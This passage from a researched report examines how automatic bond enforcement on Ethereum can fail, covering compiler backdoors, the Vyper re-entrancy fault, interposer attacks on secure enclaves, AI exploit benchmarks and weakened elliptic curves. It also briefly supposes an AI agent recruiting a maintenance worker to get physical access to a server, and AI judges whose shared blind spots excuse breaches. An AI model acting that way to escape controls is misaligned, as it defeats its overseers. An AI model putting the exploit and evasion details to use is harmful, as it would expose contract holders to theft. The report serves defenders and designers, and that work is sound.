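Defenders arguably have the advantage because they can look for faults in a new version before anyone installs it, and one repair protects everyone who updates. The Nethermind and gossipsub faults both fit this account, but they are a biased sample because an attacker who had found a similar fault would have kept it secret.

An attacker also has less to judge, since a false lead wastes some of the attacker's computing time on a private copy of the software, while a developer has to review it, perhaps along with hundreds of others. The Teku team normally receives about 100 vulnerability reports a year, and AI has raised that number sharply, according to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026). Consensys, which develops Teku, thinks the workload could lead to mistakes.

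Repairs also take time to spread. Faridi (2026), in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*, describes faults that the security company CertiK found in Besu. The developers released a repaired version on 27 July 2026 and withheld the technical details until 14 August, which gave operators 18 days to update before the details were public. But an attacker can work out what changed by comparing the two versions, and AI tools probably make that faster.

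How much client diversity helps depends on how easy faults are to find. Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of finding a crash bug in each client, and can trigger every bug found at once. If one client has 70 per cent of the stake and another has 30 per cent, the attacker must crash the larger one to stop finality. If five clients have 20 per cent each, the attacker must crash any two of them.

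| Chance of finding a crash in each client | Finality stops with a 70/30 split | Finality stops with five equal clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 81% |

Client diversity cuts the risk of a halt tenfold when faults are hard to find. It barely helps when an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault in any given client, and at 50 per cent it makes a halt more likely, because the attacker has more programs to choose from. Even then, it still protects against finalising a wrong chain, since four of the five clients would have to make the same error. If defenders use AI to bring the chance down from 10 per cent to 1, the risk of a halt falls about eighty-fold in a network with five equal clients, but only tenfold in the lopsided network. If attackers get ahead, the network with five clients loses its advantage. The cases of 2026 suggest that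 defenders are finding real faults early, but they don't show how many remain.

### When the enforcers are AI models

Some bonds will depend on AI models to notice or judge a breach. Several recent measurements suggest that models from different companies are much less independent than they look, so a panel of them may catch fewer of one model's misses than a designer hopes. AgentCity's redundant checkers are meant to catch such misses.

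In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more alike.

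Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. An AI judge could similarly excuse an AI trader's breach if it would have done the same.

Random choice is a generous baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a comparison with humans. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

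n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models with r = 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent models, and no number of additional models would raise this above 1.3. Three people with r = 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

A majority vote can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so some model gave the correct answer on about nine out of ten of the questions the majority got wrong.

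For a bond, this is a reason to send disagreements to human reviewers instead of letting the majority settle them. The reviewers would have a lot to read, and an offender could add to their work by provoking disagreements on purpose. They would also never see a breach that every model missed.

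## Contract code, compilers and secure hardware beneath automatic enforcement

Even if a panel judges every breach correctly, a program still has to move the money. A mistake in the exchange's bond contract, or in anything the contract runs on, could let the trader withdraw the $1.5 million without silencing or persuading anyone.

### The layers under a bond contract

A programmer writes the contract in a language such as Solidity or Vyper. A compiler translates this source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the blockchain stores. Every node executes the bytecode on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simulated computer inside the node's execution client. The client runs on an operating system, which needs a processor.

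| Layer | What an attacker gains by subverting it |
|---|---|
| Source code | A way to withdraw the bond that the rules permit by mistake |
| Compiler | Bytecode that breaks the rules people read in the source |
| Virtual machine | Wrong results from correct bytecode |
| Node software | Crashed nodes, or nodes that accept invalid blocks |
| Operating system | Control of the node and any keys stored on it |
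| Processor | The same control, with fewer traces |

If one node has a sabotaged processor and calculates a wrong balance, the other nodes reject its result. An attacker can usually profit from a flaw below the bytecode only if many nodes share it, as with the client faults that AI tools found in 2026. Comparing results between nodes doesn't catch a mistake in the bytecode, because every honest node runs the same bytecode and gets the same wrong result. Someone who finds the right mistake in a contract can take other people's assets with an ordinary transaction, whereas control of two thirds of Ethereum's stake doesn't let an attacker spend them.

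### Thompson's compiler

An auditor who finds the source code correct has learned little about the layers below it. Ken Thompson demonstrated this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) with a sabotaged C compiler that was itself written in C.

The trick works because a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. To add a new symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. Once the new compiler is installed, the programmer can replace the number with the symbol, because the installed compiler already translates the symbol to 11. Each later compiler gets the number from the one that built it, although the number appears nowhere in the source.

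Thompson used this to hide a back door. His sabotaged compiler recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so he made the compiler recognise its own source too, and add both changes to any new compiler it built. After compiling this version once, he could delete the sabotage from the source, because the compiled version would add it again each time it compiled the clean source.

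A compiler could sabotage bond contracts the same way, by adding an instruction that releases the money to one particular key. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. Such sabotage is harder to detect in lower layers of the system, and would be almost impossible to find in a processor's built-in microcode.

Blockchains make a sabotaged compiler easier to catch because anyone can download a contract's bytecode and examine it directly. A bond contract is short enough for a careful expert to check, but the expert will probably use a decompiler, which could itself have been built with a sabotaged compiler.

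David A. Wheeler worked out a more general reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It tests a suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source prescribes, even though its machine code looks different.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
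3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

The two files are identical if the suspect compiler has no back door and differ if it has one, unless the unrelated compiler inserts the same back door. To avoid detection, an attacker therefore has to sabotage both compilers, which may have come from different companies in different decades.

The comparison works only if a compiler always produces the same output from the same source. Developers of reproducible builds arrange this for whole programs, for example by removing the time of compilation from the finished file. Independent people can then compile the source and compare the result with the file the developer published, which reveals anything the developer's machine added. Websites that list blockchain contracts similarly recompile published source and compare the result with the bytecode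 on the chain. But everyone who uses the same sabotaged compiler gets the same sabotaged file, so reproducible builds complement Wheeler's test rather than replace it.

Neither method finds an accidental mistake in the compiler's source code. Vyper's developers made one in 2021, and it later cost far more than any known Thompson-style attack on a contract.

### The Vyper fault, July 2023

On 30 July 2023, attackers drained several pools of money on Curve, an exchange that runs as smart contracts. The pools' source code included a protection against re-entrancy, the technique The DAO's thief used in 2016, but the compiled bytecode implemented it only partly.

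In a re-entrancy attack, one contract calls another, and the second calls back while the first is waiting for it to finish. Suppose the exchange keeps several traders' bonds in one contract. Its refund function sends a trader $1.5 million and then sets that trader's recorded balance to zero. Another function lets traders transfer their balance to somebody else. A dishonest trader receives the refund through a program that immediately calls the transfer function. The recorded balance is still $1.5 million, so the program can transfer it to an accomplice, who withdraws a second $1.5 million of other traders' money.

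A lock prevents this. The refund function sets a flag when it starts and clears it when it ends, and the transfer function refuses to run while the flag is set. Vyper programmers get such a lock by marking both functions with the same lock name. Three versions of the compiler, however, gave each function its own flag, so the transfer function could run while the refund function's flag was set. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows this in the decompiled code of an affected pool, where the function for adding money checked storage position 0 and the function for removing it checked position 2.

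According to the post-mortem by Vyper's developers, the mistake came from a fix for an earlier bug. During a years-long reorganisation of the compiler, they had released two versions that could store a lock on top of other data. They withdrew both after a user noticed failing tests. In the replacement, version 0.2.15 of July 2021, they moved the code that assigns storage positions to locks and left out the check for whether a lock's name already had a position. No test entered a contract through a second function with the same lock, so nobody noticed the omission for four months.

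The developers fixed the fault in version 0.3.1 and added the missing test. But in the first part of the repair they described the fault as wasted storage space rather than a security problem, and nobody warned the projects whose contracts were already running. Those contracts could not be changed, so they stayed vulnerable for another twenty months. The security firm Ancilia counted 460 contracts that used the three versions, according to Unlock Blockchain. Far fewer were worth attacking, because a theft also required a function that paid out before updating its records and a second function through which an attacker could exploit the delay.

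The Block's *Curve Finance has recovered 70% of hacked funds, with distribution planned* (2023) puts the loss at $73.5 million. About a week later, the security company PeckShield counted $52.3 million returned, roughly 73 per cent by its reckoning, according to CryptoPotato's *Here is how much Curve Finance has recovered from its $70M hack*. Some attackers returned money after the victims offered a 10 per cent reward, and the owners of some trading bots returned what their bots had captured. In December 2023 Curve's community voted to cover the rest with $42 million of its own tokens, according to CryptoPotato. The high recovery rate gives the designer of a bond little reason to expect the same, since it depended on the people who held the money choosing to return it.

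### What a proof about a contract covers

A test tries some sequences of calls, while formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every possible sequence. A common method uses an invariant, a statement I about the contract's records that should always be true. For a pool of bonds, I could be "the money in the contract equals the sum of the recorded balances". The proof has to show that I holds in the starting state s₀, and that no permitted step from a state s to a state s′ can break it:

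I(s₀), and if I(s) and s → s′, then I(s′).

By induction, the invariant I then holds after any number of steps. This method suits a bond because a contract that only has to forfeit or return money permits few kinds of step. A verifier could prove that the bond leaves the contract only with a signed forfeiture or a valid return, and at most once.

The result depends on what the proof counts as a step. In the re-entrancy example, I is false between the money leaving and the contract updating the balance. A proof that treats each function as a single uninterrupted step does not cover that interval, which is reasonable if the lock works. With the faulty Vyper compiler, such a proof would have held for the source code but not for the contract on the blockchain.

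Verifying the bytecode removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof requires an accurate mathematical model of the EVM and clients that follow that model. After the thefts, Vyper's developers planned to work on formal verification of the compiler's output and on a written specification of the language. They needed the specification because nobody can prove a compiler correct without defining what its output should do.

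A proof also covers only the properties that someone specified. A contract that never pays anyone satisfies the rule that money must not leave twice, but it is useless to the exchange, so the verifier must also prove that a valid forfeiture eventually succeeds. That second proof assumes that a block will include the transaction. Both proofs assume that nobody can forge a signature, which is a less safe assumption since the disclosure of new cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026.

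### Secure enclaves

Verifying a contract's code does not verify a program running on somebody else's computer. If an AI agent posts a bond, its owner might promise to run an approved model with a spending limit, then run a different model. The bond contract cannot check what the machine is running.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is meant to close that gap. It is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the code in the enclave. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature. An agent-bond scheme could accept only agents with a valid attestation, or keep the key that controls the bond in an enclave running fixed rules, so that neither the agent nor its owner could use the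 key in ways the rules don't allow. Several blockchain networks already rely on attestations to decide which computers may join or receive secrets.

Researchers broke this protection three times in autumn 2025. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
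| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Theft of an Intel attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer standard | Forged Intel attestations, and theft of signing keys from AMD enclaves |

Battering RAM, built by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and at Birmingham, manipulates the signals between processor and memory. KU Leuven reports that the attack needs only brief access to the motherboard, leaves no trace and is hard to fix because the weakness is in the hardware. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the signals. The processors use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted text every time. An eavesdropper can therefore match repeated patterns to known values and work out a secret key without breaking the encryption. SecurityWeek reports the 45-minute figure for WireTap, and eSecurity Planet's *WireTap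 Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports the cost of its tools.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe what an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key. Using a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, they could falsely certify that any program was running in a genuine enclave. They passed the attestation checks of a tool for hosting AI models, including Nvidia's check on the graphics processor, while running the work unprotected. On BuilderNet, a service that assembles Ethereum blocks, a dishonest operator could have traded ahead of users without detection. Secret, a network for private smart contracts, gives every validator's enclave the same master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network's data.

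Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope, and AMD's, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), plans no mitigation for the same reason. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is the threat customers buy enclaves to resist. This objection holds for a bond whenever the party posting it also owns the machine. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but even that would not stop a trader who expects to gain $1 million.

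The need for physical access does help against an agent that runs in someone else's data centre and can act only through software. It would have to recruit someone who can open the server, such as a maintenance worker. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are therefore adding checks that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only processors from an approved list. Both measures bring back an independent custodian, since the bond's safety depends on the data centre as well as the chip. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has but an outsider would have to obtain.

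### How well AI agents exploit contracts

Attacking a contract requires no physical tampering. The code is public, the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain, and success pays immediately. These conditions also make contracts a convenient test of what AI models can do.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent received the source code, a copy of the blockchain from before the theft, a million units of the local currency and an hour to write a working exploit. It succeeded if it gained at least 0.1 units. With eight attempts each, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated money.

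Models might have read about those thefts in training, so Xiao and colleagues also tested them on contracts exploited after their knowledge ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of 34 (56 per cent), worth up to $4.6 million in total. The best models of a year earlier had exploited 2 per cent. The success rate is more informative than the dollar total, because two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money.

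In October 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scanned 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw. One flaw was in a function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards but credited them every time somebody called it. A thief independently found the other four days later and took about $1,000.

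GPT-5's scan cost $1.22 per contract, almost nothing compared with the trader's bond. Scanning a contract that holds $1.5 million is profitable on average if the chance of finding a usable flaw is better than one in 1.2 million. A larger bond doesn't make the search more expensive. Xiao and colleagues found that exploit revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful correlation with the complexity of the code.

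EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests defence as well as attack. It draws on 40 past security audits. Agents have to find flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, or drain the money on a private blockchain. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the best scores at release:

| Task | Flaws in the test | Best score |
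|---|---|---|
| Find | 120 | 45.6% |
| Repair | 45 | 41.5% |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now reports an exploit score of 71.0 per cent, from a set of 117 flaws. It suggests that agents do better at attack because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the money is gone. When searching for flaws, they sometimes stop after finding one.

OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts, argued that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. It also found at least four supposedly serious flaws that an attacker cannot exploit. Two depended on the result of a calculation falling below zero and wrapping around to a huge number, which current versions of Solidity prevent by cancelling the transaction. OpenZeppelin was developing its own AI tools, but its technical objections are specific enough for others to check.

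In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) replaced the old audits with 22 real thefts that happened after every tested model's release. The best agent identified 65 per cent of the flaws, but none of the five agents tested on exploitation carried out a profitable attack using any of them. Contrary to EVMbench, Peng and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is not the main obstacle, and that AI agents still need human auditors. Zhou works for BlockSec, which sells security audits.

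This seems to conflict with the 19 successes out of 34 on SCONE-bench, whose contracts also postdated the models' knowledge. The agents' working conditions probably explain part of the difference. SCONE-bench supplied ample starting money and a tool for finding profitable trades, while Peng's agents had to gather the tokens for an attack themselves. A serious attacker would build the tools once and reuse them, so SCONE-bench seems the better guide to what a prepared attacker could have done.

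These scores are now old. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview beat every other model it tested on an updated SCONE-bench, and on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two harder tests of attacks on software. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations that Anthropic reported for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on ExploitBench as 100 per cent. ExploitBench doesn't test smart contracts, but the skills overlap, so it would be unwise to rely on the 110 failures of March 2026 when designing a bond today.

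### Should anyone be able to change the contract?

Before deploying a contract, a developer can scan it with the best available model and fix any flaws the scan finds. If the contract is immutable, nobody can change it after deployment, but attackers can scan it again with every new model released while it still holds money.

The alternative is an upgradable contract, usually built with a proxy, which is a contract at a fixed address that holds the money and looks up its rules in a second contract. An administrator changes the rules by pointing the proxy at a new rules contract. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real attacks to test AI agents on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, and relies on upgradable contracts for the repairs. It replays both the original attack and legitimate transactions against each repair, to check that the repair stops the attack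 without blocking honest users.

Whoever controls the upgrade controls the bond, just as Bybit's attackers controlled its wallet once they had replaced the program behind it. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 2.1 per cent chance of gaining control of a 5-of-9 group. If such a group could repair half of all dangerous flaws before anyone exploited them, the risks would compare as follows:

| Chance of a dangerous flaw | Risk if immutable | Risk if upgradable |
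|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 4% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.0% |

An immutable contract is safer if its code is very likely to be sound; otherwise, an upgradable one is safer. Better AI attackers make hidden flaws more dangerous, which favours upgradable contracts, but these attackers may also get better at deceiving the nine key holders. A bond contract can be unusually short and simple, so the case for making it immutable is stronger than for an exchange like Curve.

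Requiring both parties to approve an upgrade removes the administrator's power to take the bond, but it also lets a trader who has discovered a flaw refuse the repair. A compulsory delay has a similar drawback. If upgrades take effect only after 100 days and the bond lasts 90, nobody can change the rules on an existing bond before it ends, even to repair a flaw.

A power to pause the contract is safer than a power to rewrite it, provided that a pause keeps the bond locked and stops the expiry clock. Someone who captures the pause key could then delay the return of an honest trader's money but not take it. The exchange can also keep each contract immutable and short-lived. If a bond lasts three months and the next one goes into a freshly checked contract, attackers have only three months of new models to try on each version. Curve's pools stayed vulnerable for twenty months after Vyper's developers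 had fixed the compiler.

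## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Short-lived contracts limit the damage from a flaw in the code, but they still execute any instruction with a valid signature. A trader who could forge signatures could release the bond without finding a flaw in the contract. Until December 2026, most designers treated forgery as practically impossible. Within five days that month, US agencies, two AI companies and the Ethereum Foundation gave them reasons to doubt this, although nobody has published a way to forge the signatures that protect an ordinary Ethereum account.

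### Five days of statements

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

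Nine Bitcoin developers responded on 3 December with *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026), in which they made post-quantum signatures their top priority for Bitcoin. They knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information.

Two days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their AI found the flaws behind NSA warning* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling the discovery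 new and valid.

On 6 December two researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, warned that a widely used piece of cryptography called BN254 was insecure. The same day, Buterin expressed doubts about the signatures of Ethereum's validators.

As of 7 December, neither the labs nor the agencies had disclosed which algorithms are weak or how the models found the weaknesses. The labs are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's only statement named no algorithms, and understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Outsiders can therefore only infer that the Ethereum Foundation's warning concerns the same discovery, though the inference is a natural one.

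Outsiders have looked for clues in the NSA's advice. *NSA encryption warning flags elliptic curves as bitcoin hits a two-year low* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to flag almost all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, concluded that two popular 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack probably runs on today's computers. The NSA has not confirmed this. The list is weaker evidence than it looks because the flagged methods already lacked approval for government use, but the urgency of the advice is harder to explain.

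### The mathematics beneath a bond

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone starts from the same public point G. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point K = kG, which is the sum of k copies of G. On a toy curve, y² = x³ + 7 with all arithmetic modulo 17, G can be (15, 13). 2G is then (2, 10), 3G is (8, 3) and 4G is (12, 1). Anyone who sees the public key (12, 1) can find the private key, 4, by trying each possible k.

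Ethereum's accounts use the same equation with a 78-digit prime instead of 17, on a curve called secp256k1. Computing K is still quick, because repeated doubling reaches enormous multiples in a few hundred steps. Recovering k from K is the discrete logarithm problem. The best published general method takes about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security. Each lost bit halves the work. An attacker performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years at 128 bits and two weeks at 80.

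Different parts of automatic forfeiture rest on different mathematics:

| Part | Cryptography | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers, releases and heartbeats | secp256k1 signatures | Giving orders in the owner's name |
| Validators' blocks and votes | BLS12-381 signatures | False votes and false evidence |
| Proofs in some rollups, bridges and privacy services | BN254 | Withdrawing other people's money |
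| Links between blocks, and fingerprints of data | Hash functions | Replacing data without changing its fingerprint |

BLS12-381 and BN254 are curves that allow a pairing, a function e that takes two points and satisfies

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab).

To sign a message, a validator turns it into a point M and publishes S = kM. Everyone else checks that e(G, S) = e(K, M). Both sides equal e(G, M)^k, so the check succeeds without revealing k. Signatures can be added together, so one 96-byte signature can represent thousands of matching votes.

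The pairing also gives attackers a second route, because it turns the problem on the curve into one in a larger number system, where faster methods exist. Before December, progress on those methods had already reduced BN254's security from 128 to about 102 bits, according to Zellic's *BN254 security level*, and the cryptocurrency Zcash had switched to BLS12-381 for that reason. The reduction made BN254 about 67 million times easier to attack, but the attacker above would still have needed 160,000 years. Drake and Sanso's warning therefore implies that BN254's security has fallen much further.

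### What the Ethereum Foundation called insecure and safe

Applications use BN254 for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a contract verify that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, pays anyone who proves knowledge of an unspent deposit. In common versions of these proof systems, the founders generate public points from secret numbers and then destroy the numbers. Anyone who can recompute the numbers from the points can forge a proof of anything, including ownership of a deposit that never existed.

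CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that Drake and Sanso called BN254 insecure even against ordinary computers. Drake thought well-resourced attackers could break it, and that one forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, which held about 306,000 ETH ($444 million). Nobody can repair Tornado Cash's contracts because they are immutable, so the researchers told users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks. About 5,150 ETH left in the first three hours. At that rate, emptying the pools would take a little over a week.

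The Foundation's researchers also considered Ethereum's base layer safe and told holders of ETH and tokens in ordinary wallets that they did not need to do anything. The warning therefore does not apply to the trader's bond if it is held in a contract on Ethereum that checks ordinary signatures. The bond may be at risk on a validity rollup that relies on BN254, because a forged proof could make Ethereum accept false balances.

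Buterin was less reassuring about validators, describing BLS12-381 as "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe" (quoted in Halvorsen, *Buterin*, 2026). He was relying on unverified rumours, so this is a well-informed guess. His view is compatible with the Foundation's advice, since people who only hold ETH can do nothing about validators' signatures.

### Forged orders

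If an attacker could compute a private key from its public key, the attack's success rate s would be close to 1, and only its cost c would still protect the bond. The earlier condition then becomes c ≥ G + T, where T is the value of everything else the key controls. If a trader plans a $1 million fraud, and one key controls both the trader's bond and $20 million belonging to other traders, computing the key is worthwhile at any cost below $21 million. If every bond had a separate key, and the contract could return money only to the trader who posted it, the trader would pay no more than $1 million to compute the key.

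Separate keys give less protection against someone who attacks many at once. With the best published general method, breaking 100 keys on one curve takes only about ten times as much computation as breaking one.

Heartbeats become just as easy to forge. The attacker can compute the key without the security chip, so they don't need malware or a kidnapped clerk, and loading the chip with only thirty heartbeats at a time no longer helps.

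Splitting the private key among nine holders gives no protection either, even if they are all honest, careful and in different countries, because anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can compute the private key from the public key alone. A multisig contract that requires five signatures does slightly better, since the attacker has to compute five keys, which takes a bit more than twice the work of computing one.

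An Ethereum address is a hash of the account's public key, and the key itself stays hidden until the account first signs something. The exchange can therefore reserve a fresh account for forfeiture and use it only once. An attacker would then see the public key only when the forfeiture is on its way into a block, and would have to break it within seconds. The heartbeat key lacks this protection because it signs every day.

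Forging a signature gives an attacker only the powers of the key's owner. A validator already has its own key, so it can't use forgery to skip the exit queue and escape slashing. The larger danger is that someone else forges a validator's signature to get it slashed.

### Forged evidence

An attacker who had computed an honest validator's key could sign two contradictory messages in its name and pass them to the next proposer. Every node would find the signatures valid and deduct the penalty from the validator's bond. A bond's withdrawal address is normally fixed, so the attacker could destroy the money this way but not steal it.

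The correlation penalty makes this worse. If the attacker framed validators holding a third of the stake, those validators would lose their entire stake, about $21 billion at the 6 December price. If each validator had the maximum bond of 2,048 ETH, the attacker would need only about 7,100 keys.

An attacker would profit more from extorting an operator than from destroying its bonds. An operator with 3 per cent of the stake would lose about 9 per cent of its bonds, or roughly 120,000 ETH ($175 million), if all of its validators were framed at once. An attacker could frame one validator as a demonstration and demand $50 million to leave the others alone. The exit queue would keep the operator from leaving in time.

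False accusations weaken deterrence, as in the earlier captured-enforcer example, and forgery could make them common. If honest validators lose their bonds with probability f and cheats with probability d, deterrence requires (d − f)B ≥ G, where B is the bond and G is the gain from cheating. With G at $1 million and d at 0.9, the required bond is $2.5 million when f is 0.5 and $10 million when f is 0.8. When f reaches 0.9, honest validators are as likely to lose their bonds as cheats, so no bond is large enough to deter cheating.

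Accountable safety would also fail, because a signature does not identify the signer if outsiders can forge it. Validators who had conspired could claim that their votes were forged. Users organising a fork against them would lose their best evidence, and might delete the bonds of validators whose votes really had been forged.

Developers could respond by turning off slashing until validators had new keys. That would protect honest validators, but it would also let real offenders escape the penalty, much as if an attacker had disabled the enforcer.

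### Signatures that do not use curves

The simplest hash-based signature needs only a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse. The signer generates 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes their fingerprints. A message's own fingerprint has 256 bits, and for each bit the signer reveals one number from the matching pair, the left one for a 0 and the right one for a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published fingerprints. Each revealed number is 32 bytes, so the signature takes up 8,192 bytes. Each key is safe to use only once, because every signature reveals more of the secret numbers, so practical schemes bundle many keys under one fingerprint.

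Lattice signatures rely on a different problem, finding small numbers that solve a large system of equations. They are also shorter than hash-based signatures. Signatures in NIST's main lattice standard take about 2,400 bytes, while the smallest in its hash-based standard take 7,856.

Ethereum favours hashes, which offer an attacker less mathematical structure to exploit. Buterin supported that choice in October but left open using lattices later, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*. Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography on 30 November, but the two labs said the newly disclosed weaknesses were unrelated to that research. NIST's hash-based standard is among those the labs called unaffected, which is indirect evidence that common hash functions are safe too.

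The difficulty for Ethereum is the volume of signature data. If 30,000 validators vote in each twelve-second slot, even the smallest standard hash-based signatures would total about 236 megabytes per slot. These signatures can't simply be added together like the present ones, so developers want to replace each large batch with one short proof that all its signatures were valid. *Ethereum’s Quantum-Safe Privacy Push Faces Scaling Costs* (Brooks, 2026) describes EIP-8288, a proposal to combine signatures and proofs this way, but reports that it requires heavy computation and that there are disputes over which scheme to use.

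A bond contract can avoid the problem because it accepts so few instructions. Each of the nine key holders picks two long random numbers, one for forfeiture and one for release, and the contract stores a hash of each of the eighteen numbers. Once five holders have revealed their forfeiture numbers, the contract forfeits the bond. A thief who copies a number from a pending transaction gains nothing, because the number can only be used to bring about the same result.

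Heartbeats can work similarly. The exchange picks a random number, hashes it 365 times and gives the last result to the contract. It then works backwards through the results, revealing one each day, and the contract checks that hashing it once gives the result it received before. An attacker who can break every elliptic curve still cannot produce tomorrow's heartbeat, but malware on the exchange's computer can. The contract also depends on validators to process its transactions, and their signatures use the elliptic curve BLS12-381.

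### Moving bonds that are already locked

| Who | Plan | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Zcash | Quantum-resistant signatures | December 2026 |
| BNB Chain | First deployment on a test network | January 2027 |
| Bitcoin developers | Draft proposals | End of January 2027 |
| Solana | Post-quantum security for assets | March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migration of their own systems | First half of 2027 |
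| Ethereum's validators | Hash-based signatures | No date |

The targets for Zcash, BNB Chain and Solana come from Baird (2026), in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*. Bitcoin's target is only a date for drafts, which its users may reject. Maldonado (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, that Ethereum developers had sped up the work on validators without setting a date. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* describes the successor scheme as undecided.

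Even with a new scheme ready, Ethereum's current rules would require validators to withdraw bonds held under old keys and deposit them again. Moving all the bonds through the exit queue would take about two years, or about five months with the faster exits planned for the next upgrade.

Developers could instead change the rules so that validators can register new keys without leaving. They would have to decide who may approve a new key. Approval by the old signing key is unsafe, because anyone who can forge its signatures could register a key of their own. The owner's withdrawal account is a better choice, but it usually depends on secp256k1, and its public key is visible if it has ever signed anything. A signature from an old key can safely approve a new one only until attackers can forge it.

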